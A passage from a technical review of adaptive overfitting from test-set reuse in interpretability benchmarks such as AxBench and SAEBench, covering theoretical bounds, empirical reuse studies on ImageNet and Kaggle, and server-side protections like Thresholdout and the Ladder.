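of the truth with probability 1 − δ, where λ ranges from 0 to 1. The first term limits how much the analyst can overfit and shrinks with more noise (a smaller ρ). The second is the noise itself. Whoever runs the suite picks the ρ that makes the sum smallest.

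One alternative is sample splitting, which gives each query its own fresh share of the items. With k queries, each score is computed from n/k items, and nothing the researcher learned earlier can bias it. The table compares the approaches for a small and a large suite.

| Approach | 20 queries, n = 500 | 2,000 queries, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All configurations fixed in advance | 0.08 | 0.008 |
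| Adaptive, exact scores rounded to two decimals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Adaptive, sample splitting | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive, noisy answers | 0.56 | 0.12 |

On the small suite, noisy answers have the worst guarantee. Rogers and colleagues found the same pattern, with published bounds beating sample splitting only when the dataset and the number of queries were both large. They also showed that better proofs could not tighten the bounds for noisy answers much, because with n = 5,000 and up to 50,000 queries, they constructed an analyst whose actual error came within a factor of 2.5 of their bound.

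That analyst is trying to overfit, but interpretability researchers are not. Two lines of work try to use this difference. One limits how much information from the test suite a published method can contain, and the other limits how much researchers remember.

### Rip van Winkle's Razor

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) uses the length of the description a researcher must give for others to reproduce her method. If the description takes s bits, the method is one of at most 2^s that could be described in that length, so 2^s can replace K. The number of models the community tried along the way doesn't matter, which is a great advantage when the number of unpublished runs can only be guessed.

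Taken literally, the idea fails for modern networks, because a description that lists every parameter, or all the computer code, is so long that the bound exceeds 1. Arora and Zhang therefore measure the length of a description written for an imagined referee. He is informed, meaning he knows everything anyone knew when the test set was created, and unbiased, meaning he knows nothing discovered since. Like Rip van Winkle, who slept for years, he has just woken up and has to reproduce the latest result.

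The referee must be both informed and unbiased. Being informed lets him understand "train with momentum 0.9" without explanation. To be unbiased, he can't know about batch normalisation, a technique newer than the test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The technique may have become popular because it did well on such test sets, so a description that uses it has to explain it. Because the referee's way of turning descriptions into models can't depend on the test items, the 2^s descriptions correspond to a set of models fixed in advance.

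For a classifier f with error rate p̂ on N test items, Arora and Zhang prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than

p* = p̂ + √( 2 ln 2 × p*(1 − p*) × (s + log₂(C/δ)) / N )

where s is the length of f's description in bits and C is the longest length allowed. Since p* appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation for it. The proof adds up the chances of a large error over all descriptions of each length and then over all lengths up to C, which is where the term log₂(C/δ) comes from. The factor p*(1 − p*) is the variance of a pass-or-fail item, so this bound is also tighter for classifiers that rarely fail.

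Arora and Zhang applied it to ResNet-152, an image classifier. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among its five best guesses, was 4.49% on the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers use for testing. To measure the description length, they wrote out a description and counted the bits in each part. They turned equations into graphs, in which each node and arrow takes a few bits. Batch normalisation takes about 100 bits and the sequence of layers takes 86. For ordinary English they tried two rates, one bit per character and ten bits per word. The per-word rate is based on a technical vocabulary of 875 words.

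They also had to decide whether the referee knows AlexNet, an earlier network from which ResNet-152 inherited much of its training procedure. AlexNet's creators developed it on a 2010 dataset and submitted their paper before the 2012 contest began, so it may be independent of the later test images.

| What the referee knows | Cost of English | Length of description | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
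| AlexNet | 1 bit per character | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| AlexNet | 10 bits per word | 556 bits | 7.89% |
| Not AlexNet | 1 bit per character | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| Not AlexNet | 10 bits per word | 1,032 bits | 9.49% |

So ResNet-152's true error is at most 3 to 5 percentage points above its measured error, even though tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet. The worst-case bound for adaptive queries is useless once the number of queries passes the number of test images.

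The same calculation for an SAE method is less encouraging. An example is the output-score filter, explained to a referee whose knowledge ends just before Wu and colleagues drew the AxBench concepts. He knows about SAEs, the Gemma models and the published lists of features, but not which 500 concepts the suite contains. He might need these instructions: "Amplify each feature on the prompt 'In my experience,'. Score it by how much likelier the tokens its direction favours become. Drop features scoring below 0.01." That is 160 characters, or 160 bits at the lower rate of one bit per character. He would also need to know the layer, the range of steering strengths and how to combine the judge's ratings, so 300 bits in total seems a fair guess.

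For scores between 0 and 1 with unknown variance, the razor's margin is √(ln 2 × (s + log₂(C/δ)) / (2n)). With s = 300 and Arora and Zhang's C of 5,000, this is 0.47 at n = 500 and 0.21 at n = 2,500. A margin of 0.1 at n = 2,500 requires a description of at most 55 bits, or five words at ten bits each. At n = 500, even an empty description would give a margin above 0.1. ResNet-152 would get no useful bound from 500 images. The razor gives a useful bound on ImageNet because the suite has 50,000 items and the error rate is low.

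A description-length bound is tighter for choices the referee already understands. If he knows the steering menu, a researcher needs only 17.4 bits to tell him which of its 174,720 configurations she used. A new idea such as the filter takes many times more bits to describe than all the ordinary settings together.

The razor's most obvious weakness is that it has researcher degrees of freedom of its own. The decisions about AlexNet and English change the description length by a factor of 2.4, although they move the bound by only about two percentage points. Too long a description only loosens the bound. Giving the referee too much knowledge is more serious because it can make the bound false. Inventing a shorthand after seeing which method won can do the same, so Arora and Zhang allow compression only if every paper uses the same scheme.

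The referee uses his own random seeds, and the result has to hold for most of them. A researcher who ran 20 seeds and published the best result has to include its seed in the description, which adds about 4.3 bits and requires both to use the same random number generator.

### Researchers who forget

The analyst who combined 100 noisy features had to remember all 100 results and give them equal weight. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, ask what happens if people don't do this. They describe an analyst by her state of knowledge h, which she updates after every answer a:

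h_t = ψ_t(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The analyst's next query depends only on her current state, h_t. If the state could hold everything she had seen so far, she could overfit as badly as the worst-case analyst, so Zrnic and Hardt restrict how the state changes.

A progressive analyst has a recency bias. If two such analysts remember different pasts but receive the same new answer, the distance between their states shrinks by at least a factor λ, which is below 1:

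‖ψ_t(h, a) − ψ_t(h′, a)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

Zrnic and Hardt also assume that states have a finite resolution Δ, as they would if she remembers numbers to a few decimals. After enough rounds, an old answer's influence falls below Δ and disappears. If each answer is a single number and enters her state with at most full weight, only about the last

M = ln(1/((1 − λ)λΔ)) / ln(1/λ)

answers can affect her next query. With Δ = 0.01, M is 9 for λ = 0.5 and 67 for λ = 0.9. The earlier argument about histories then applies to M answers instead of all k, and the total number of queries enters only through a logarithm:

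ε = √((M·ln 101 + ln(2k/δ)) / (2n))

A conservative analyst has an anchoring bias, so she gives less and less weight to new answers until they no longer change her mind. If the weight falls by 10% per round, it drops below 0.01 after 44 rounds, and her later queries depend only on what she learned before then. With noisy answers, Zrnic and Hardt get an error of order (M ln k)^(1/4)/√n for this analyst, where M is now the number of rounds until she stops learning.

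Interpretability teams that mostly respond to the latest few papers behave like a progressive analyst, while a community that settled on layer 20 early and kept using it behaves like a conservative one, at least in its choice of layer.

But it is harder than it looks to show that an analyst has forgotten earlier results. Zrnic and Hardt also prove that an analyst who sees only her last few queries and answers can overfit as much as one who sees them all. She can hide old results in her new queries, for example in the later decimals of a steering coefficient, and read them back when needed. Research communities unintentionally do something similar when teams copy defaults that someone once chose because they scored well.

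The bounds also depend heavily on the assumption of finite resolution. Without it, the state keeps a faint trace of every old answer, and Zrnic and Hardt show that both a progressive analyst and the conservative analyst described here can then overfit as badly as any other analyst. They defend the assumption by pointing out that computers store numbers with limited precision and people usually look at only the first few digits.

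Arora and Zhang object that the hypothesis about researchers' short memories is "ultimately untestable" and gives no advice on how to avoid or detect overfitting. Rogers and colleagues see it as a possible explanation for why worst-case bounds are so far from what happens in practice, but say it yields guarantees only for analysts whose behaviour somebody can inspect. Some algorithms can be inspected in this way. Gradient descent with shrinking steps, for instance, is a conservative analyst by definition, but nobody knows how to measure λ for a research community.

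### Where the community estimate falls

The table applies these bounds to the central estimate of 2,800 queries on AxBench. The values are for scores between 0 and 1, so they double on AxBench's scale.

| How the 2,800 configurations came about | n = 2,500 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | 0.048 | 0.108 |
| Progressive community, λ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Progressive community, λ = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
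| Any adaptive process, noisy scores | 0.84 | Over 1 |
| Any adaptive process, exact scores | Over 1 | Over 1 |

The row for noisy scores is hypothetical, since AxBench users see exact ones.

The uncertainty about the number of queries matters little. If everything had been fixed in advance, the bound at n = 500 would be 0.094 for the low estimate of 187 queries and 0.123 for the high estimate of 100,000. In the worst adaptive case, the bound is 0.93 even with 187 queries, so better counts wouldn't help there either. For SAEBench, if all the configurations were fixed in advance, the central estimate of 4,800 queries gives a bound of 0.23 with 113 datasets and no useful bound with five.

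The bound on overfitting depends on how researchers came to try each AxBench configuration. Anyone could have listed the available layers, widths, steering strengths and templates before the suite appeared, so for those choices the bound for the full menu, 0.126 at n = 500, is a fair limit no matter how adaptively people searched. That menu doesn't include the output-score filter or any other method designed around earlier AxBench scores. For these methods, the existing bounds can't exclude a large error with only 500 concepts.

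## Do exceeded bounds mean that published results are overfitted?

No, researchers who exceed a bound lose the guarantee that their scores are accurate, but the scores may still be accurate. Rerunning the published methods on fresh test items would check this directly. Large tests of this kind in image classification and machine learning competitions found far less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case bounds allow, but most used much larger test sets than interpretability researchers do.

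### New test sets for two image benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller images. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years and had commonly tuned their settings on the original test images. To make the new images comparable, the team took them from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, then used them to test models from about a decade of research.

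| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points | Drop on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
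| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

Every model did worse on the new images, which could be due to adaptive overfitting to the old images, harder new images, or chance in drawing the new ones. Chance explains at most about one point of the drop on ImageNet. The other two causes can't be told apart from a single model's results, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. If later models owed their progress to tuning on the test images, each extra point of accuracy on the old images would have brought less than a point on the new ones. It brought about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet, and the ranking hardly changed.

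This rules out severe overfitting, but harder images can hide a mild form because they widen the differences between good models. The last column of the table corrects for this by converting each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, before subtracting. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and if all the images become harder by the same amount, all classifiers drop equally on this scale.

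The CIFAR-10 models drop by almost equal amounts. On ImageNet, the drop grows slightly, from 0.32 for Fisher vectors, which predate deep learning, to 0.36 for the best model. If the best model had also dropped by 0.32, it would have scored 73.6% instead of 72.2%. Adaptive overfitting could explain this 1.4-point difference, though new images that vary more in difficulty would produce the same pattern.

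Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the difficulty of a test set can change. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, all correctly labelled. The sets differed in agreement, the share of paid labellers who had matched each image to its category. Compared with the original images, models scored 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest agreement and 11.8 points lower on the set with the lowest, which is the one in the table. That set's average agreement was slightly above that of the original images (0.73 against 0.71), so agreement alone can't explain why models scored lower on it.

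Reuse could still have inflated all scores by the same amount, which a comparison between models would not reveal. As evidence against this, Arora and Zhang point out that scores for models from before ImageNet dropped about as much as scores for later ones. Recht and colleagues say a proper test would need new images drawn at random from exactly the same population as the old ones.

### Hidden scores on Kaggle

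Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, provides that kind of test. It randomly splits each competition's test set into public and private parts. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

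In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely. In the other, the organisers confirmed that the split had not been properly random. The worst-case bound can be much larger than the actual overfitting, as it was in one speech recognition competition. Contestants made 24,263 submissions against a public set of only 3,171 recordings, so the bound for adaptive queries is far above 1. Yet the top 10% of submissions did about one point better on the private recordings than on the public ones. It probably helped that no contestant saw all the results in detail, so each team adapted mainly to its own scores.

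There was some overfitting. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the top submissions scored about one point lower on the private data than on the public data. With 59,657 public items, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Roelofs and colleagues compared the gaps with those that random splits would produce. In the four largest competitions, the gaps were most surprising among the top 10% of submissions and least surprising among teams' first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but so would picking the top 10% by public score.

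Two more competitions had large gaps among their top submissions. One had a public test set of 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 items, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat both as outliers because small test sets give noisy scores and make it easier to work out which items are public. The outliers may be the better comparison for interpretability, because sparse probing in SAEBench also has many examples but only five datasets, and spurious correlation removal has two.

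### Do the same protections apply to interpretability?

The clearest difference between ImageNet and interpretability benchmarks is test set size. For a classifier that is right 78% of the time, the standard error on ImageNet's 50,000 test images is 0.2 percentage points. Even so, the best model on the old images came third on the new ones and the fourth came first, after a gap of only 0.4 points between them on the old images. AxBench has 500 concepts per site, and many comparisons between SAEs depend on differences close to the noise of the metric. Large gaps, such as the one between prompting and SAEs on AxBench, are much more reliable.

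A benchmark is also harder to overfit when the models compared on it are similar. If two models are equally accurate and disagree on a share d of n items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). Suppose both are right on 90% of 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the images, and the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. If they disagree on only 5%, it is 0.22 points, so choosing the better score inflates the result less. Recht and colleagues observed that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors. Variants of one SAE may also share many errors, which would limit overfitting when a researcher tunes sparsity or layers. Prompting, finetuning and SAE steering work in very different ways, so their errors probably overlap less.

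Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) studied a third protection, having more classes, in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. In their setup, an attacker submits k sets of guessed labels for n items, sees only the accuracy of each set, and combines the guesses to overfit as much as possible. With two classes, the excess can reach the order of √(k/n). With m classes and a moderate number of queries, it is at most about √(k/(mn)), apart from logarithmic factors, so an attacker needs at least m times as many queries for the same excess.

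On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Feldman and colleagues' best attack gained only about three points with 5,000 queries, even though they used an existing classifier to narrow down the likely labels. Arora and Zhang object that the theoretical result relies on an unnatural data distribution and may have little bearing on real datasets. Having many classes also can't fully explain the Kaggle results, because some of those competitions were scored by AUC, a measure normally used with two classes.

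Interpretability has little of this protection. Concept detection has only two classes, present or absent. Steering has no correct label to guess, but researchers who run AxBench themselves can see the ratings for every concept, whereas Kaggle contestants see one average. Suppose a researcher has two equally good features for each concept and picks the one with the higher test score. If the errors in the two scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, her average rises by 0.56 × 0.2 ≈ 0.11 through luck alone. That is nearly as large as the 0.120 lead of difference-in-means over SAEs at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. Adding more concepts wouldn't reduce this excess, because she makes a new choice for each one. AxBench prevents this error for the steering factor by tuning it on separate instructions, but not for features that a researcher picks by looking at the final ratings.

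Researchers may also limit overfitting to a benchmark by ignoring most of its results. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may behave like the Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that reports a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. They would then learn little about the test items from failed attempts. This fits AxBench less well, because low scores also attracted attention there. Arad and colleagues redesigned SAE steering in response to its poor results, as did Jørgensen and Hansen.

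Automatic judges add two further problems. Wu and colleagues ran their judge with random sampling, so the same response could receive different ratings on different runs. A researcher who selects by score may benefit from lucky ratings, but a rerun would remove that advantage. Consistent judging errors are harder to find, because a method that scores well due to them will score equally well on fresh concepts with the same judge. Jørgensen and Hansen saw several responses that matched the concept but still got a concept rating of 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, though there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method.

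### A partial rerun of AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen partially tested AxBench on a fresh sample by checking SAE steering and prompting on 100 randomly drawn features, and their results were largely in line with the original ones. The check is imprecise because a method that averages 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 2 can have a standard deviation of up to 0.59 across concepts, which gives a standard error of up to 0.06 for 100 features. They also used different layers and clamped features, and the effects of these two choices could have cancelled out.

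More importantly, they reran the methods that were least likely to be overfitted. Wu and colleagues included SAEs and prompting as existing baselines, and nobody had spent months improving them on the 500 concepts. The rerun therefore supports the original scores for these two methods, but it gives little evidence about methods that other teams designed after seeing AxBench results.

### Rescoring AxBench on unused concepts

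A better test is possible because Wu and colleagues sampled the 500 concepts from much larger lists. For layer 20, they released 15,582 concepts for Gemma-2-2B and 16,000 for Gemma-2-9B, so more than 15,000 per model remain unused. These come from the same lists as the 500, unlike the new ImageNet images, and cover a similar mix of subjects. For Gemma-2-2B, for example, 69.3% of the full list concerns ordinary text, compared with 71.6% of the 500.

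The released training data are less comparable. Wu and colleagues limited example responses for the large lists to 64 tokens, so these responses average 62 tokens instead of about 102. Methods that learn from examples could do worse on the unused concepts because the examples are shorter. Researchers should generate new training data for both groups of concepts with the same model and length limit. This would be cheap, since 144 examples cost Wu and colleagues about $0.008 per concept.

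Researchers should also generate new responses for the original 500 concepts and have one judge rate them together with the responses for unused concepts, in mixed order. Otherwise a change in the judge could look like overfitting. If a method's score falls when the test is repeated on the original concepts with the same settings, training data and judge, the published score benefited from lucky responses or ratings. If it falls further on the unused concepts, the method suited the original 500 particularly well.

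Some methods have already used the larger lists. Wu and colleagues trained a model on the large list, excluding the 500 test concepts, to turn a concept's description into a steering direction. The proposed test would give the wrong result for that model, because the 500 test concepts are the only ones on the list that it wasn't trained on.

### What would count as overfitting?

Even with identical procedures, the unused concepts could turn out slightly harder or easier. Methods that nobody tuned on AxBench, such as difference-in-means, show how much of a drop comes from this. If A is a later method, B an untuned one, and S a score, the quantity of interest is

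D = [S_A(old) − S_A(fresh)] − [S_B(old) − S_B(fresh)]

A clearly positive D means that A lost more than B. If later methods consistently have a positive D, and those with more tries have a larger D, adaptive overfitting is the likely cause. A change in ranking is weaker evidence. For example, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.731 and LoReFT, a finetuning method, scored 0.722. Noise alone would be enough to explain a swap between them.

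Retesting only the top-scoring methods can create a false alarm about overfitting, because of regression to the mean. The top score on AxBench is the highest of K scores, so it is probably exaggerated and will tend to fall on fresh concepts even if no team adapted its method to the benchmark. Researchers can avoid this by retesting every method, or by choosing methods by publication date instead of rank.

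The number of fresh concepts needed depends on how much a method's score varies between concepts. The table below shows the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 between methods.

| True drop | Fresh concepts to show that the old score was too high | To show more than ordinary luck, one method alone | To show more than ordinary luck, compared with an untuned method |
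|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 200 | 320 | 90 |
| 0.07 | 400 | 2,000 | 240 |
| 0.05 | 780 | Impossible | 840 |
| 0.035 | 1,600 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | Impossible | Impossible |

Researchers need only a precise average over fresh concepts to find out whether an old score is too high. Attributing the excess to reuse is harder, because a method fixed in advance could also have been lucky on the original 500 concepts. For one method, that luck has a standard error of 0.5/√500 = 0.022, which adding fresh concepts cannot reduce. Comparing two methods on the same concepts removes the luck they share, which is why the last column allows smaller drops.

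Under the same assumptions, the central estimate of 2,800 queries implies that the top AxBench score is about 0.035 too high. With 1,600 fresh concepts, researchers would have a good chance of detecting that excess, but they couldn't reliably attribute it to reuse by comparing only one pair of methods. Testing methods in groups would help, since comparing four later methods with four untuned ones on 2,000 fresh concepts would let them detect an average excess of about 0.022. The AxBench leaderboard already has entries from four later papers. Each steering method would need 280,000 responses for the 2,000 fresh concepts, four times as many as for the original 500.

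## How can a benchmark keep the number of tries small and known?

Benchmark builders can limit what researchers learn from the test items, or replace the items before anyone has learned much about them. They can also send every score through a server, which makes it possible to count the tries exactly. Three algorithms for such a server have proven guarantees, but two of them guarantee little or nothing on suites of a few hundred items.

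### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The researcher develops her method on a training set, while the server keeps a holdout set that she never sees. When she submits a method, the server does the following:

1. It computes the method's average score on both sets.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold T plus some random noise, it returns the training score. She learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
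3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Most answers therefore contain very little information about the holdout items, and the noise hides the effect of any single item. Dwork and colleagues prove that with m queries, all answers are within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, as long as fewer than B of the submitted methods overfit the training set. Putting their constants together, the simpler of their two proofs needs a holdout of

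n ≥ 1,536 × B × ln(4m/β) / τ²

For 20 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, β = 0.05 and the smallest possible budget of one, the guarantee requires about 1.1 million items. Even a tolerance of 1, the whole range of the score, would formally require more than 11,000, so the guarantee is useless for a few hundred concepts.

Thresholdout can work well with fewer items than the proof requires. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training items, 10,000 holdout items and 10,000 attributes of pure noise. From the attributes that passed a check on the holdout, she kept the 500 that best predicted the label in training. With an ordinary holdout, her classifier's measured accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout with T = 0.04 prevented this overestimate, and it still let her find a good classifier in a second simulation with 20 informative attributes.

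With 500 items in each set, a threshold of 0.04 would be too strict. At a pass rate near 50%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 0.032, so about one in five sound methods would exceed the threshold by chance and use up budget. A threshold of 0.1 would avoid this, but the returned score could then be wrong by 0.1 without anyone noticing.

The same paper has a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, that suits small suites better. The server answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the holdout score differs from the training score by more than 0.05, and stops after a set number of failures. With 20 questions and a limit of two failures, there are at most 1,350 possible sequences of answers, so the researcher can reach at most 1,350 configurations. By the union bound, all their holdout scores on 500 items are within 0.10 of their true scores with 95% probability. A method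 that passes the check then has a true score within about 0.15 of its training score. This margin is still wide, but the bound for 20 adaptive queries with scores rounded to two decimals was 0.30 before any threshold was added.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best method so far. Blum and Hardt (2015) use this fact in *The Ladder* to release less information. The server stores the best published score. If a new submission beats it by more than a margin η, the server publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the submitter doesn't learn how close she came.

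On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can rise by η only about 1/η times. This keeps the number of possible histories small even after thousands of submissions. After k submissions, the chance that the published score differs from the true score of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

The table shows the smallest ε + η that this formula guarantees with 95% probability, if the benchmark builder chooses the best margin in advance.

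| Test items | 20 submissions | 2,800 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 2,500 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 50,000 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The number of submissions hardly matters, which is a great improvement on exact scores, whose bound was above 1 at 2,800 adaptive queries. But an error of 0.47 with 500 concepts is too large to be useful. The best margin for 500 items and 20 submissions is about 0.12, or 0.24 on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale. That is twice the lead of difference-in-means over SAEs at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, so the leaderboard would hide a lead of that size.

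Blum and Hardt also describe a version without a fixed margin. The server compares the new method with the current best on each item, and publishes the new score if the average improvement exceeds one standard error. If the differences between two steering methods had a standard deviation of 0.5 across 500 concepts, the margin would be only 0.022. Blum and Hardt call this use of a significance test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or adaptive choices.

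They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition with 3,600 public test items, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm. In a simulated attack that combined random guesses on 4,000 labels, Kaggle's system reported a strongly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random guess. Ladder scores therefore still include the inflation that comes from picking the best of K tries, and readers still have to subtract it.

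SAEBench's builders could base the margin on the minimum reliable differences that Chanin measured, such as 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature. The margin would have to be larger to also allow for the choice of datasets.

The Ladder is also weaker if one group can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) says that M accounts require on the order of M/ε³ items, ignoring logarithmic factors. If constants are also ignored, ten accounts and an error of 0.1 would need 10,000 items. Research teams that read each other's papers resemble several accounts held by one person. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to run the Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of for each team.

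### A private test set with few submissions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) has a simpler protection, a private test set with a weekly limit on submissions. MIB evaluates methods that find circuits and methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers can download the training, validation and public test sets, but to get a score on the private test set, they upload their circuits or their mapping from activations to features, and the server evaluates them. The instructions in MIB's code repository limit each user to two submissions per week, "to discourage hill-climbing on the private test set".

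A user could still make 104 submissions in a year. If they all had a true pass rate of 60% and independent errors, the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors too high. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each private set. The smallest, of multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, has 50 items, and the largest, of easy science questions, has 1,188. The best score would be too high by 0.17 with 50 items and by 0.04 with 1,188. MIB's circuit scores are not pass rates, so these figures only illustrate how much a larger set reduces the excess.

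Few teams have used MIB so far. The shared task, a competition based on the benchmark, attracted four teams with ten methods. Because every private evaluation goes through the server, its operators can count the submissions exactly.

MIB also removes the choice of circuit size as a degree of freedom in circuit discovery. Researchers must submit either circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's components, or importance scores from which the server builds them. The final score summarises performance over all nine, so researchers can't pick the size that happens to look best.

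Teams can still choose what to report. One circuit score, CPR, rewards circuits that do the task well, and another, CMD, rewards circuits that behave like the full model. On the multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, one team's entry had a better CPR (1.22, where higher is better) than every baseline that scores single connections, but its CMD (0.45, where 0 is best) was the worst of any method apart from random circuits. Teams can also choose which combinations of model and task to enter. The entry with the best CPR covered only three of the 11 combinations, though Arad and colleagues point out in their report on the shared task that limited computing resources may explain such gaps.

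A method can score lower on private items for reasons other than overfitting. In one MIB task, the model must identify who receives an object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public sets. A method may score lower on the private set because it overfitted the public items or because the new words are harder for it.

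### New items and held-out layers

Replacing the test items removes any luck that a method had on the old ones. In one current contest, the organisers first score every submission on 50 public and 50 private neural networks with random weights, as they explain in the AIcrowd forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. Each team then picks up to two submissions, which the organisers rerun on newly generated networks. At most two submissions per team can therefore benefit from luck on the new networks, however many the team made before. If the two are equally good and have independent errors, the higher of their two scores will be only 0.56 standard errors too high on average.

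AxBench could do something similar. It has more than 15,000 unused concepts per model at layer 20, enough for about 30 releases of 500 concepts. At the original price, training examples for each release would cost about $4. The main expense would be rerunning the old methods. If the 12 ranked steering methods each needed the full 70,000 responses, one site would take 840,000 responses. The old scores can't simply be reused, because an unchanged method would score differently on a new set of concepts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, the difference between its scores on two releases would have a standard error of 0.032.

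New concepts also remove any advantage that a copied default gained by luck on the old ones. They don't protect against choices that suit the judge or the two Gemma models, because every release uses the same judge and models.

Researchers can protect against some of these choices by keeping whole layers or datasets out of development, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with layer 17 and four forums. A method that works on the held-out layer is less likely to depend on peculiarities of the layer used in development, but success on one layer is weak evidence of how the method would do on others. Holding out datasets also makes development scores noisier. If a researcher sets aside 40 of the 113 datasets in sae-probes, and the noise is independent across datasets, the noise in her scores rises by about a quarter. Setting aside two of the five datasets in the original sparse probing metric raises it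 by a similar amount but leaves only two for the final check.

| Protection | Main cost | Choices it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | A hidden holdout, noisy answers and a limited budget | Which metric and which results to publish |
| The Ladder | Small improvements and failed attempts get no score | The same, plus luck in the best score |
| Private test set | Hidden items and a server to run submissions | Choice among submissions, metrics and tasks |
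| New concepts for each release | Rerunning old methods | Settings that suit the judge or the models |
| Held-out layers or datasets | Less development data, new SAEs if none exist for the layer | Judge, metric and anything else shared with development |

### What one paper can report

A single team can make its number of tries known without a server, most usefully by logging every configuration it scores on the reporting items, including the runs it abandons. The log should include each run's settings, random seed and score on every item. The team should also publish its selection rule as code so that others can rerun it on resampled items.

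Suppose a paper reports only that its best configuration scored 0.637 on 600 items. A reader who suspects up to 24 tries but doesn't know how correlated they were can't tell how much to deduct between 0 and 0.039. If the paper also provides each configuration's score on every item (14,400 numbers for 24 configurations), the reader can calculate that the errors correlate at 0.8. Then, if the configurations are equally good, the deduction is 0.017 and the corrected score is 0.620.

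The full distribution of scores shows whether that assumption is reasonable. At a correlation of 0.8, noise alone would give the 24 scores a standard deviation of about 0.009. If the observed standard deviation is 0.03, about nine tenths of the variance comes from real differences between configurations, and a deduction of 0.017 is probably too large. Teams can correct the best score themselves and report both values, but readers need per-item scores to check the correction.

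Releasing the code and models behind the scores also helps. Chanin published the code and SAEs from the audit of SAEBench, including training snapshots, so others can score close variants on new datasets and measure how strongly the variants' errors correlate.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose two tools for autointerpretability scores. The first is a stability check, in which the researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw of example passages. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5, and the top-ranked features of any two runs should overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. None of their own four metrics reached the correlation threshold when the draw changed. They also looked for a check that takes fewer resources, but the descriptions stayed very similar even when the scores changed a lot.

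Their second tool is a minimum reporting checklist with five entries:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text corpus
- the number of example passages and how the researcher selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- at least one measure of stability

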